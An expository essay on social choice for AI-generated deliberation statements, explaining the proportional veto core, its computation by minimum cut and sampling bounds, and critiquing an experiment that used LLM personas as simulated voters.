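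No coalition can ε-block the remaining statements, for the same reason as in vote by veto. If a coalition T could block one, its members would have used all their vetoes on statements outside S. Those vetoes add up to |T|(1 − ε)/n, which is at least |T|/n − ε, but the statements outside S would together weigh less than that.

The guarantee cannot be improved in general, because if all voters share one ranking and no single statement has positive probability, the ε-PVC is exactly the top ε of the distribution. For a language model, the guarantee means that at least 5 per cent of what it writes has a critical ε of 0.05 or less. Recognising such a statement takes more samples than producing one.

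### Computing it with a minimum cut

Five voters form only 31 coalitions, few enough to check by hand, but 100 voters form more than 10³⁰. Chooi and colleagues avoid the search by extending Ianovski and Kondratev's method for the ordinary core. It works on a finite list of m equally weighted statements and turns the question into one about a network of pipes:

1. Connect a source to each voter with a pipe of capacity m.
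2. Connect every statement except the one under test to a sink, with a pipe of capacity n.
3. Connect each voter to every statement they like less than the one under test, with a pipe of unlimited capacity.
4. Find the cheapest way to cut pipes so that nothing can flow from the source to the sink, where cutting a pipe costs its capacity. Call the total cost K.

The critical ε is then

$$\frac{2nm-n-K}{nm}-1$$

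In the example, n is 5 and m is 4, so each voter's pipe has capacity 4 and each statement's pipe has capacity 5. To test A, we connect each of its three supporters to M, B and Z, which they like less than A. The two dissenters rank A last, so they have no outgoing pipes. Cutting the three supporters off from the source removes 12 units of capacity, and cutting the three statements off from the sink removes 15. The minimum cut is 12, so the critical ε is (40 − 5 − 12)/20 − 1 = 0.15.

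To test M, we connect the three voters to B and Z, and the two voters to Z and A. Cutting off all three statements gives a cut with capacity 15. The capacity is 18 if we cut off the two voters as well as B and Z, 22 if we cut off the three voters as well as Z and A, and 20 if we cut off all five voters. The minimum cut is therefore 15, and the critical ε is (40 − 5 − 15)/20 − 1 = 0. The minimum cuts for B and Z are 13 and 5, which give 0.10 and 0.50, as in the table.

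The method works because the pipes left uncut identify a coalition and its set S. The coalition is the voters still connected to the source, and S is the statements still connected to the sink. Unlimited pipes can't be cut, so no pipe runs from a voter in the coalition to a statement in S. This means that everyone in the coalition prefers every statement in S to the one under test. The limited pipes have a total capacity of 2nm − n, so those left uncut have a capacity of 2nm − n − K. Dividing that by nm gives the coalition's share of the voters plus S's share of the list. The minimum cut makes this sum as large as possible, so it finds the strongest objection.

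For A, the surviving voters are the two dissenters and the surviving statements are M, B and Z, so the calculation also shows who objects. With a standard algorithm, the running time grows at most in proportion to nm(n + m)², so the calculation is practical for 100 voters and 100 statements.

### How the weights change the result

The example assumed equal weights, and the results depend on that assumption. If there are only two kinds of statement, the weight of one kind is exactly the share of voters that a coalition must exceed to overrule it. For example, a kind with a weight of 0.7 can be overruled only if more than 70 per cent of the voters prefer the other kind.

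This explains how the measure handles the earlier case of 99 neutral statements and one insult. A clone-independent rule such as Schulze lets a majority of, say, 51 per cent elect the insult. With D as the standard, any group of more than 1 per cent of the voters can veto it, and overruling the neutral statements would take more than 99 per cent.

But the minority is protected only because the model rarely writes the insult. If it wrote the insult half the time, the 51 per cent could overrule the neutral statements and the other 49 per cent could not veto the insult. The measure would then give the same result as Schulze. The weights can therefore protect a minority, but how well they do so depends on the model.

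In the five-voter example, the scores also depend on how often the model writes each statement, even if the voters' rankings stay the same. Let w be the weight of A. The critical ε of A is 0.4 − w when w is below 0.4, and 0 otherwise. Provided that B weighs no more than 0.6, the critical ε of M is 0 until w reaches 0.4, and w − 0.4 after that. If the model writes A a quarter of the time, A scores 0.15 and M scores 0, so M is common ground. If it writes A half the time, A scores 0 and M scores 0.10.

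Bad statements in D also make the other statements look better. Suppose half of what the model writes is nonsense that all five voters rank last, and A, M, B and Z share the other half equally. Then A, M and B all have a critical ε of 0. The two dissenters can no longer veto A because they would have to use their veto on the nonsense. A low critical ε is therefore meaningful only if D consists of statements that people would take seriously.

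### Equal weights for everything

One way to avoid choosing weights is to treat all statements alike. In voting theory, a rule is neutral if renaming the alternatives doesn't change the outcome. Chooi and colleagues point out that any neutral rule implicitly gives all alternatives equal weight. For infinitely many alternatives, the counterpart of equal weights is a uniform distribution.

They show what can go wrong with an example in which the alternatives are all the numbers from 0 to 1. Of 100 voters, 99 like only the number 0, and one likes only the number 1. Under a uniform distribution, each single number has a weight of 0, so the result depends on how the voters rank numbers they don't care about. If they all break ties in favour of higher numbers, the 99 rank 1 second, and nobody can block it. The remaining voter ranks 0 last and can block it alone, because everything above 0 has a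 total weight of 1 and the voter needs a weight of just over 0.99. The critical ε is therefore 0 for the one voter's favourite and 0.01 for the favourite of the other 99. The natural extension of the Borda count also ignores sets of weight 0, so it may choose a number that nobody likes.

For text, a uniform distribution would be even worse. Nearly all strings of 100 words are gibberish, so the sensible statements together would have almost no weight. No group short of the entire electorate could block any of them, and nearly every sensible statement would have a critical ε close to 0.

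Two earlier papers nevertheless use equal weights, for problems where volume is a natural measure of size. *Fair Federated Learning via the Proportional Veto Core* (Chaudhury, Murhekar and colleagues, 2024) studies parties who train one model together without sharing their private data. The alternatives are possible settings of the model's parameters, and each party prefers settings that are more accurate on its own data. The weight of a set of alternatives is its share of the total volume. Chaudhury, Murhekar and colleagues prove that the ε-PVC is never empty by letting the parties take turns discarding their least favourite settings, with each party discarding a little less than 1/n of the total volume.

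In practice, the algorithm doesn't use the whole volume, mainly because the calculation over all settings is intractable. It first trains a model in the ordinary way. It then samples settings near that model, taking an equal number for each party in the direction that improves that party's accuracy, and looks for the core of this finite set. Sampling this way also replaces the uniform distribution with one that gives each party the same number of proposals and leaves out most of the useless models. In one test with 100 parties on a standard set of images, every party liked the chosen model at least as much as 95 per cent of the sampled models, compared with 88 per cent for ordinary training. These percentages don't cover all possible models.

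In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) apply the idea to people who want different things from one automated decision-maker, such as one that chooses which of several warehouses to inspect. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The points for all possible policies fill a many-sided solid. There are far too many policies to list, so they replace a policy's rank with the fraction of the solid that a person likes less than that policy. Each of the n people then takes a turn removing about 1/n of the solid's volume, and the algorithm returns the remaining policy with the highest total reward.

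Equal weights are easier to defend here than for text, since every point in the solid is a policy someone could carry out. Chaudhury and colleagues had already noted that their definition works with any finite measure in place of volume. Chooi and colleagues use this flexibility and also prove how much weight the ε-PVC has, while the earlier papers show only that it exists.

The papers also differ in how much slack they allow. Both earlier definitions require ε to be below 1/n, so even a single person keeps some protection. Chaudhury and colleagues show that each party must then like the result at least as much as a share 1/n − ε of all the alternatives. Chooi and colleagues set no such limit. In a population of a million, a slack of 0.01 removes all protection from groups of up to 10,000 people. This loss may be unavoidable when an organiser can ask only a sample of the population, but it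 weakens the claim that the core protects groups of every size.

### Weights from the voters

The suggestion by Chooi and colleagues to give more weight to statements that people value more amounts to a particular choice of D. Each voter i has a utility $u_i(a)$ for every statement a, scaled so that each voter's utilities add up to 1, and the weight of a statement is the average:

$$\mu_D(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i(a)$$

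This is the distribution that results from picking a voter at random and then a statement with probability proportional to how much that voter values it.

These weights lead to a guarantee. Suppose that a share of at least x + ε of the voters rank every statement in S above every statement outside it, and that S has more than a share 1 − x of the total utility. Then the ε-PVC lies entirely within S. The proof takes one step: the weight of S exceeds 1 − x, which is at least 1 − |T|/n + ε, so this group can block everything outside S. In particular, if slightly more than half the voters rank a statement first, and it has more than half of the total utility, it is the only statement in the ε-PVC. (The paper's version for single statements has x where the theorem has 1 − x, apparently a slip. The two agree at one half.)

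The example of the five voters shows how this affects a compromise. Suppose each voter divides 10 points among the statements. If the three give 6 to A and 4 to M, and the two give 6 to B and 4 to M, then A has a weight of 0.36 and a critical ε of 0.04, while M has a critical ε of 0. If the three instead give 9 to A and 1 to M, the weight of A rises to 0.54, its critical ε falls to 0, and that of M rises to 0.14. It seems fair that a committed majority should count for more than a lukewarm one, but the three would have a good reason to exaggerate. The fixed budget of 10 points limits how much they can gain by exaggerating, but it doesn't remove the incentive.

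Weights from the voters can turn the core into a form of majority rule. Kizilkaya and Kempe (2023) showed this for finite lists of candidates in *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion*, before Chooi and colleagues wrote about statements. They allow any weights on the candidates and interpret them as public support. Equal weights give the ordinary core and protect minorities. If the weights are each candidate's first-place votes, a candidate whom more than half the voters rank first always wins. Weights between these two produce a range of rules. In the five-voter example, first-place votes give A a weight of 0.6, B 0.4 and the others nothing, and A becomes the only statement in the core.

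This matters because an organiser might well build D by asking people, or a model imitating them, to write down their own position. Suppose 60 per cent of the population belong to one camp and so write 60 per cent of the statements. If they prefer all of their own statements to a compromise, they can block it, and its critical ε is at least 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. Under such a D, any majority with this preference can block a compromise. The other camp can't, since 0.4 + 0.4 is less than 1.

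In their experiments, Chooi and colleagues draw D from the voters by having a language model write one statement from the perspective of each simulated person. But the prompt asks for a "bridging statement" that both reflects the person's values and aims to find common ground. D therefore contains each simulated person's idea of a compromise, which seems much better suited to the purpose than a collection of their favourite statements. The search for common ground also begins with the prompt, before anybody has voted.

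They tried three other ways to generate statements: with no persona, after showing the model 100 existing statements, and with both a persona and those statements. They kept the simple persona method, partly because it "gives a more interesting distribution of alternatives". That is a sensible reason for comparing voting rules, but an organiser distributing veto rights among real people would need a better one.

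### Who chooses the distribution

Whoever chooses D therefore decides how much each group can veto. An organiser could protect the present speed limits without tampering with any votes, by writing a prompt that makes the model propose them 80 per cent of the time. If the only other option were lower limits, more than 80 per cent of the voters would then have to agree to overrule the present ones. A new version of the model could also shift the weights in D without the organiser intending it.

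Chooi and colleagues accept that D must be chosen carefully and be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest that a language model may often be neutral enough, especially a base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. They cite a 2024 study suggesting that base models are politically more moderate than finished ones. A developer could also fine-tune a model for the purpose, or draw D from the voters.

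The appeal to moderate models is the weakest of these suggestions. A model that mostly writes moderate statements makes moderate positions hard to veto and radical ones easy to veto. This is a political choice that many people would be happy with, but people with radical views have no reason to regard it as neutral. Drawing D from the voters is easier to justify to them because each voter contributes equally, though the prompt still determines whether voters contribute demands or compromises.

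Their remark about neutral voting rules is a better answer to the objection. Every method has weights. In an ordinary vote they depend on who writes the list, and in the Habermas Machine on what the fine-tuned model happens to produce. The organiser has this power whether or not D is explicit, but making D explicit lets participants examine it. They could read 100 statements drawn from D before the vote and object if one side's position hardly appeared.

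An organiser could also compute the critical ε under several distributions that different groups consider fair, and prefer statements with a low critical ε under all of them. In the five-voter example, M has a critical ε of 0 under every distribution that gives A at most 40 per cent of the weight and B at most 60 per cent. People who disagree about D could still agree on M if the distributions they propose stay within those limits.

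## Finding a statement in the core by sampling

Calculating a critical ε requires a complete list of statements and every voter's ranking of them. An organiser who uses a language model has neither, and can only generate more statements with the model and ask some of the voters what they think of them. Chooi and colleagues prove that this is enough to find a statement in the ε-PVC with high probability, however large the population is.

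### Two kinds of query

A generative query draws one statement at random from D, for instance by rerunning the same prompt. A discriminative query asks one voter for either the worst statement in a set (a min-query) or the better of two (a pairwise query).

Fish and colleagues had already divided queries into generative and discriminative ones, but their generative queries are much harder to answer than drawing from D, because the model has to find the statement that scores best on a formula based on people's preferences. Their model wrote well for a given set of people but struggled to choose the set, so they chose several sets in a separate step, had the model write a statement for each, and kept the highest-scoring statement. Any language model can draw from D correctly, because D is defined as whatever the model writes.

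### The algorithm

1. Draw τ statements from D.
2. Pick a voter at random, ask which of the remaining statements they like least, and strike it out.
3. Repeat step 2 until one statement is left.

This method runs vote by veto on a sample of the voters and a sample of the statements. It uses τ generative queries and τ − 1 min-queries, and it may sample the same voter more than once.

In the five-voter example, suppose the model is equally likely to write A, M, B or Z, and three draws produce A, M and B. Two randomly chosen voters then strike out one statement each. Of these statements, A's three supporters like B least, and the two dissenters like A least.

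| First voter | Second voter | Struck out | Winner | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter of A | Supporter of A | B, then M | A | 36% |
| Supporter of A | Dissenter | B, then A | M | 24% |
| Dissenter | Supporter of A | A, then B | M | 24% |
| Dissenter | Dissenter | A, then M | B | 16% |

M, the only statement in the core, wins only 36 per cent of the time across all possible sets of three draws, compared with 30 per cent for B and 29 per cent for A. Even Z wins 5 per cent of the time, because the model may write it two or three times in a row.

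Larger samples are far more reliable. With 100 draws, M wins about nine times in ten, and B wins most of the rest. B's critical ε is exactly 0.10, so B also counts as a success if the organiser accepts a slack of 0.1. The algorithm then fails about once in a hundred runs.

### Why a sample is enough

The winner is always in the core of the sample, by the same argument as for vote by veto. We still have to show that if the whole population can ε-block a statement, the sampled voters can block it too.

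Suppose a statement x is outside the ε-PVC. Then there is a coalition T whose members all prefer the same set of statements S to x, and T's share of the voters plus the weight of S is more than 1 + ε. Both quantities may be lower in a sample, but if each is lower by at most ε/4, their sum is still more than 1 + ε/2. The members of T in the sample can then block x, so x can't win.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how often a random sample is further off than that. The probability that a given share falls short by more than ε/4 in a sample of size τ is at most

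$$e^{-2\tau(\varepsilon/4)^2}=e^{-\tau\varepsilon^2/8}$$

Two shares have to be about right for each of the τ statements, so the total probability of failure is at most 2τ times this number. If δ is the probability of failure that the organiser will accept, Chooi and colleagues show that the following sample size is sufficient:

$$\tau=\frac{8}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\left(\frac{32}{\varepsilon^2\delta}\ln\frac{32}{\varepsilon^2\delta}\right)$$

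With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, τ is about 10,800. The probability that a single share falls short is then at most about 1 in 700,000. There are 21,600 shares, so the probability that any of them falls short is at most about 3 per cent, which is within the 5 per cent allowed.

The population size doesn't appear in the formula, partly for the same reason that a poll of a large country needs no more respondents than a poll of a small one. *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections* (2015) similarly shows that, under plurality voting, the number of ballots needed to predict the winner depends on the margin of victory, but not on the number of voters or candidates.

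A further difficulty for the core is that the number of coalitions grows exponentially with the number of voters, so no modest sample could represent all of them accurately. The proof avoids this by using only one blocking coalition, and one set S, for each bad statement in the sample, so the number of coalitions the sample has to represent doesn't grow with the population.

### Producing a good statement and recognising it

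Far fewer draws are needed if the sample only has to contain a good statement. The ε-PVC has a weight of at least ε, so each draw has at least that chance of landing in it. The probability that m draws all miss is at most (1 − ε)^m, and ln(1/δ)/ε draws are enough to bring it below δ. For δ = 0.05, the numbers are:

| Slack ε | Draws that probably contain a statement in the ε-PVC | Draws for which the theorem guarantees finding one |
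|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15 | 2,400 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 10,800 |
| 0.05 | 60 | 48,000 |
| 0.01 | 300 | 1,500,000 |

At ε = 0.1, an organiser with 30 statements therefore probably has a good one but may not know which it is. Lowering the risk of failure, δ, from 5 to 1 per cent raises τ comparatively little, from 10,800 to about 12,200.

Some of this gap is unavoidable. Suppose the model only ever writes two statements, one for lower speed limits and one for the present limits, and half the voters prefer each. The model writes one of them 61 per cent of the time, but the organiser doesn't know which. With ε = 0.1, the voters who prefer one statement can block the other if the model writes theirs more than 60 per cent of the time, so only the more frequent statement is in the ε-PVC. Four draws have a 98 per cent chance of including it, but the organiser needs about 55 draws to tell with 95 per cent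 confidence which statement is more frequent.

The same problem arises if the model writes both statements equally often, but 61 per cent of the voters prefer one of them. The organiser then has to question about 55 voters to find out which statement the majority prefers. From examples like these, Chooi and colleagues prove that any algorithm that always succeeds needs at least on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² queries of each kind. Halving the slack ε therefore roughly quadruples the number of queries needed.

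This matches the theorem's rate of growth, apart from a logarithmic factor, but at ε = 0.1 the example shows only that some cases need about 55 draws, far fewer than the theorem's 10,800. The theorem's figure is also higher than necessary, because the proof leaves half of the slack unused. By the same reasoning, allowing each share to fall short by almost ε/2 would reduce the sample to about 2,300. So 10,800 draws are certainly enough, but comparing that figure with 30 exaggerates how much harder it is to recognise a good statement.

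### Asking about two statements at a time

A long list is hard to judge, so Chooi and colleagues also give a version that uses pairwise queries. The voter compares two statements, then compares the worse one with the next on the list, and repeats this until the list ends. Finding the least favourite of k statements takes k − 1 questions. With 10,800 statements, the first voter would answer 10,799 questions, and all the voters together would answer about 58 million.

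Choosing the questions better would not reduce their number much in the worst case. With n voters and m = n + 1 statements, any voter can block the statement they rank last, so the algorithm has to check that no voter ranks a statement last before it can be sure that the statement is in the core. Chooi and colleagues construct cases in which this takes at least nm/2 pairwise questions. Striking out statements one at a time takes exactly nm/2, which is the minimum in those cases. An organiser who wants to ask fewer questions has to sample fewer statements or fewer voters, or accept less certainty.

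### What real voters can answer

Nobody will read 10,800 statements, which would total about 1.4 million words at 126 words each, the average length of the Habermas Machine's statements in the comparison with human mediators. *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* gave each participant only five pairs of viewpoints, because people in a pilot study felt that more would be tiring and make their ratings less reliable.

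Polis handles long lists by showing each user only some of the statements. That doesn't work for this algorithm because it needs to know one person's least favourite of all the remaining statements. Some ordinary voting rules have the same problem. Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz (2024), in *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes*, prove that neither plurality nor instant runoff can be computed if each voter sees only part of the list. This holds even if every part leaves out just one candidate and the organiser knows exactly how the population ranks each part. In the worst case, no method does better than picking a winner at random. Borda can be computed from questions about pairs, and so can Schulze, because it uses only the margins between pairs.

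Replacing the core with a more familiar rule doesn't necessarily make a long list manageable, because a rule such as Schulze can still require many questions. In *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions*, Shah and Yu (2026) suppose that voters reveal their rankings one place at a time, from the top. They compare the number of questions a method asks with the smallest number that would have settled the result in hindsight. The worst-case ratio can be kept to about two for plurality, and for Borda it grows no faster than the square root of the number of alternatives. For Schulze and every other rule that always elects a Condorcet winner, it grows in proportion to the number of alternatives.

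In practice, one can use a small sample and give up the theorem's guarantee. This may matter little, since the theorem has to hold for even the most difficult populations. In the five-voter example, 100 draws were plenty, and in Chooi and colleagues' tests on simulated voters, 20 voters and 20 statements were nearly always enough.

The other option is to predict the voters' answers. The Habermas Machine's reward model learned from people's rankings of four statements at a time, according to *habermas machine*, a summary of the study on the forum LessWrong. The model scores each statement separately, so it could rank thousands. General-purpose language models are less suitable for ranking a long list all at once. When Chooi and colleagues tried this with 100 statements, even the most capable models often produced useless rankings, such as the order in which the statements were presented.

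The theorem assumes that every answer is correct. If a model predicts the answers, the guarantee applies to the voters' predicted opinions, which may differ from their real ones. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether language models could answer personality questionnaires as particular people would, and found that many stayed close to the population average. Political opinions may be easier to predict from a paragraph that states them. But predictions that stay too close to the average would be especially harmful here, because they make dissenters look like everyone else.

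Suppose that 40 per cent of a population rank the statements as the two dissenters do, but the model misclassifies half of them as supporters of A. Only 20 per cent then appear to rank A last, too few to block it when A makes up a quarter of D. The 80 per cent who appear to support A can block M. A becomes the only statement in the predicted core, although its true critical ε is 0.15. Drawing more statements would only make the algorithm more likely to choose A.

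For slates, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) prove in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* that if predicted ratings may be off by a certain amount, no method can guarantee a result that falls short of the ideal by less than twice that amount. Chooi and colleagues prove nothing comparable for the core, so it is unclear how accurate a reward model would have to be.

### Sixteen candidates and four finalists

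Chooi and colleagues ask whether the Habermas Machine's 16 candidates and four finalists are enough to find common ground. If D is the distribution of statements its fine-tuned model writes for a given group, 16 draws have at least an 81 per cent chance of including a statement with a critical ε of at most 0.1. With the 32 candidates that *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* gives as an example, the chance is at least 96 per cent. The true probabilities are higher whenever the ε-PVC is larger than its minimum possible size.

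With 16 candidates, 95 per cent certainty requires a slack of about 0.17. That is large for a group of five, where each person is only 20 per cent of the voters. A lone dissenter could block a statement only if they preferred more than 97 per cent of the model's output to that statement. The guarantee from 16 candidates is therefore somewhat useful to two or three people who agree, but almost useless to one person alone.

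The four finalists come from separate runs, so the system draws 64 candidates in all. At least one very probably has a critical ε of 0.05 or less. The weak point is the selection, because the Schulze method can discard that candidate in the simulated election.

A veto rule would work with the existing numbers of voters and candidates. If each of the five predicted voters strikes out three of the 16 candidates, the one left is in the core of the 16. The participants could then do the same with the finalists, but four finalists are too few for any one participant to have a veto. With six, each of the five could strike out one, and the remaining statement would be in the core of the six according to their real preferences. They would have to read two more short texts, but each could be sure of avoiding the finalist they liked least.

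## How the test with simulated voters was built, and how far to trust it

In March 2026, Chooi and colleagues published an experiment that compares voting rules by the critical ε of the statements they choose. All the voters were simulated. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, a small model from 2025, wrote the statements and ranked them, and each time it was told to answer as a particular invented person.

### Voters, topics and statements

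The invented people come from a public set of personas. To make it, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024, *PERSONA*) took census records of real Americans, added personality scores and a few quirks, and had GPT-4 fill in open-ended fields such as lifestyle. GPT-4 also removed about 8.5 per cent of the profiles for being inconsistent. Chooi and colleagues started with 1,000 personas and kept the 815 who were over 18.

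One of the simulated voters is a 72-year-old widow who works as a nurse in a care home. She is a Catholic and a conservative Republican, likes gardening, and collects vintage medical equipment. Her profile doesn't mention abortion or the Electoral College, so the model has to guess her views on them, presumably from her party and religion. The Habermas Machine has more information about its participants' views, because each of them writes a paragraph about the question itself.

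The researchers drafted 13 policy questions. To measure how polarising each one was, they had 100 simulated voters rate 100 statements from 0 to 10, and counted a question as more polarising the closer its average rating was to 5. They kept the three most polarising questions by this measure (abortion, the Electoral College and healthcare) and the three least polarising (policing, the environment and trust in elections). The measure is crude, since a question on which everyone answered 5 would count as extremely polarising. Its ranking of policing and trust in elections among the least divisive subjects in the United States is also surprising. The voters may have been rating conciliatory statements about policing, which divide people less than the rival positions do.

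For each topic, the researchers planned ten runs of the following procedure:

1. Draw 100 personas and have the model write one statement as each of them.
2. Have the model rank all 100 statements as each persona.
3. Pick 20 voters and 20 statements at random, and let each voting rule choose a winner from those voters' rankings of those statements. Do this four times.
4. Calculate each winner's critical ε from all 100 voters' rankings of all 100 statements, with equal weights.

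This gives 40 small elections per topic, although the published percentages for two topics, the environment and trust in elections, are consistent with only 36. The elections are not independent tests, because each set of four uses the same rankings. Each voter and each statement counts for 1 per cent, so the critical ε can only change in steps of 0.01.

### Adding a statement to finished rankings

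Some of the methods in the experiment write a new statement instead of choosing one of the 20. To score it, the researchers need to know where each of the 100 voters would rank it. They tried four ways of getting this from the model. The model could name the new statement's position among all 100 statements at once, or within each of five blocks of 20, in which case the researchers added up the five positions. It could also compare the new statement with every other one separately, or repeat the whole ranking with the new statement included.

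To test these methods, the researchers had the model reinsert ten statements that each of 100 simulated voters had already ranked. They chose to repeat the whole ranking because this came closest to the original positions at an acceptable cost. The test shows that the model puts a statement in roughly the same place both times, but not that a real person would put it there.

The new statement gets a weight of zero in D, and the original 100 keep their equal weights. The researchers can then score all methods against the same distribution, but new statements are at a slight disadvantage. A voter who ranks an existing statement last prefers 99 others to it, with a total weight of 0.99, which isn't enough for one voter in a hundred to block it. A voter who ranks a new statement last prefers all 100 others, with a total weight of 1, which raises the new statement's critical ε to 0.01. The disadvantage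 is never larger than 0.01, but many of the differences between methods are smaller than that. As a baseline, the researchers also inserted randomly chosen statements by other personas, which on average scored about the same as random statements already on the list.

### Rankings that follow the order of the list

Models often return a long list in the order they received it, so Chooi and colleagues did not have the model rank all 100 statements at once. Asking about two statements at a time would have cost an estimated $1,485 for the full experiment, so they tested two cheaper methods. In one, the model scores every statement. In the other, it picks the top ten and bottom ten statements, then repeats this with the rest until all are ranked. They also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model reasons before it answers.

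| Method | Reasoning effort | Different rankings among 100 voters | Correlation with the order of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | Minimal | 99 | −0.126 |
| Scores | Low | 100 | −0.987 |
| Scores | Medium | 98 | −0.952 |
| Top and bottom ten | Minimal | 79 | 0.029 |
| Top and bottom ten | Low | 98 | 0.043 |
| Top and bottom ten | Medium | 100 | 0.033 |

When the simulated voters scored the statements at low effort, their rankings almost exactly reversed the order in which the statements appeared. If every voter saw the statements in the same order, they would seem to agree almost perfectly, and the last statement would look like common ground. Yet all 100 rankings were different, so counting the different rankings is a poor test of whether the rankings are meaningful.

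The researchers chose the top and bottom ten at low effort. The correlation of 0.043 makes it unlikely that list order determined these rankings, but it doesn't show that the personas did. The rankings had a correlation of 0.802 with those at medium effort, so the votes depend partly on a setting unrelated to the voter.

There is some reason to think that the voters shared few opinions about these statements. On five of the six topics, between 71 and 74 per cent of all the statements were in the core, which is close to Ianovski and Kondratev's figure of 73 per cent for 100 voters who rank 100 candidates at random. On the sixth topic, abortion, 58 per cent were in the core. The votes can't have been purely random, though, because a few statements did much worse than chance would allow.

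The prompt is a likely cause. It required every persona to write a bridging statement of two to four sentences, without using the first person or referring to the author's identity. A hundred such statements are probably so similar that voters have little reason to prefer one to another, and coalitions therefore rarely agree on a long list of statements they like better than any given one. Even a statement picked at random has an average critical ε of only about 0.01 on those five topics, which leaves little room for any method to do better. The experiment mostly tests how well a method chooses among compromises, and much less whether it can find a compromise among partisan demands.

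A further problem is that the same model, gpt-5-mini, writes the statements and votes on them, and apparently also acts as the mediator when a method requires a new statement. If it favours certain phrasing, it will use that phrasing as the mediator and prefer it as the voters. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, found this kind of bias when they had language models grade debates between simulated citizens. GPT-6-sol gave its own arguments 2.75 out of 3 for how well they justified their position, while models from other companies gave them 1.95. Using another company's model for the voters would be a simple way to check for this bias.

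### Do personas answer like real people?

To test their approach, Castricato and colleagues asked 80 people to imitate 20 of the personas, and GPT-4's choices agreed well with theirs. But this only shows that GPT-4 answers much as the participants think, say, a conservative Catholic nurse would. Checking whether conservative Catholic nurses do answer that way requires asking them. Researchers who use personas often neglect this question. Of the 63 studies reviewed in *Whose Personae?* (2025), only 22 explicitly discuss whether their personas are representative.

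Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, compared simulated people with the real people they were meant to imitate. They gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then put new questions to both the person and the model in 19 studies. On a scale where 1 means no error, the model's accuracy was 0.748. It was 0.746 when the model was given only the person's demographics, 0.734 when it had no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. An earlier test had found the same simulated people 88 per cent as accurate as real people reproducing their own answers, which is less impressive given how well random answers do.

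A voting experiment depends more on whether the simulated answers reflect the differences between people. Across people, the correlation between real and simulated answers averaged only 0.20, and it was lower on political questions. Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, but Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which did no better overall.

The veto core also depends on which voters agree with each other. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used a long-running Dutch survey to test whether personas reproduce these patterns of agreement. They sorted 500 respondents into clusters by their answers, sorted the corresponding personas in the same way, and compared the two groupings. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and persona type scored about 0.01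 or less, and the best scored 0.13. The clusters of real people may be loosely defined, which would make them hard to reproduce. Even so, personas are probably a poor guide to which people would form coalitions.

Jia and colleagues' results for individuals were little better. GPT 5.4 gave a respondent's exact answer 47.8 per cent of the time with no information about them, 50.7 per cent when given their background, and 53.1 per cent when also given their earlier survey answers. The personas did improve the overall distribution of answers, so they are more useful for estimating what a population thinks than for predicting what a particular person thinks.

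Personas are also too uniform. Peng and colleagues found that simulated answers varied less than real ones on 154 of 164 measures. Jang and colleagues gave Korean personas the original questionnaires from national surveys, in which respondents pick their two preferred options. Two GPT-6-sol personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair 46 to 47 per cent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for two real people. In a simpler version with two options per question, every persona preferred flexible working for parents to higher parental-leave benefits, compared with 61 per cent of the public.

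The GPT-6-sol personas were no more reliable at reproducing differences between demographic groups. In 110 comparisons, they matched the direction of the real difference 49 times and reversed it 51 times. Giving each persona a full life story didn't help. The average gap from the public was 31 percentage points with the story and 30 with demographics alone, so details like the nurse's gardening and medical antiques may not make her votes more realistic.

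The errors also lean left. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated about a million American personas, some of them by Castricato and colleagues' method. The personas' simulated opinions moved further left as a language model wrote more of their descriptions. With the most detailed personas from Llama 3.1 70B, the Democrats won every state in the simulated 2024 presidential election. Personas built only from census data came closest to the real result.

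Chooi and colleagues' own set of personas may have a similar slant. They searched the ideology field for keywords and counted 431 progressives and 255 conservatives among the 815 adults. The count is rough, because a persona counts as progressive if the field contains a word such as "humanism" or "environmentalist". Any slant affects the critical ε twice, because the voters and the distribution D both come from the same personas.

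Peng and colleagues also found that their simulated people were more favourable than the real ones to anyone who donates to both political parties. This is only one result, but it suggests that simulated voters may like compromise more than real voters do.

Simulated voters are even less suitable for testing discussion or a round of critiques. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) used data from 526 Americans who took part in a 2019 deliberative poll. The participants' hostility to the other party fell by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10 after the event. Among personas that read balanced information, hostility rose by 0.50 points with GPT-5.1 and fell by 1.36 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Jang and colleagues had personas debate in groups of six. With five of the six models tested, the groups ended up with nearly the same split of opinion whether or not members could see each other's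 arguments. Chooi and colleagues' main experiment avoids this problem because its voters never discuss anything.

### If real voters are less alike

Greater similarity among voters doesn't improve every score. If all 100 voters had the same ranking, a random statement would have an average critical ε of almost 0.5, and every voting rule would choose the same winner. The rules produce different results when voters form organised camps. Suppose 60 of 100 voters put a statement first and the other 40 put it last. Plurality, instant runoff and Schulze all elect it, and its critical ε is 0.39. If personas fail to reproduce such camps, the experiment probably understates how badly a minority can fare under these rules.

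The voting rules would therefore likely rank in the same order with real voters. Chooi and colleagues also found this order in data from real elections, including votes from the Habermas Machine experiments. The theorems about the core and sampling don't depend on the personas.

It is less certain that 20 voters and 20 statements are enough. In the five-voter example, which has two clear camps, the sampling algorithm sometimes picks a statement outside the core even after 100 draws. A real population this divided may need larger samples than the personas did.

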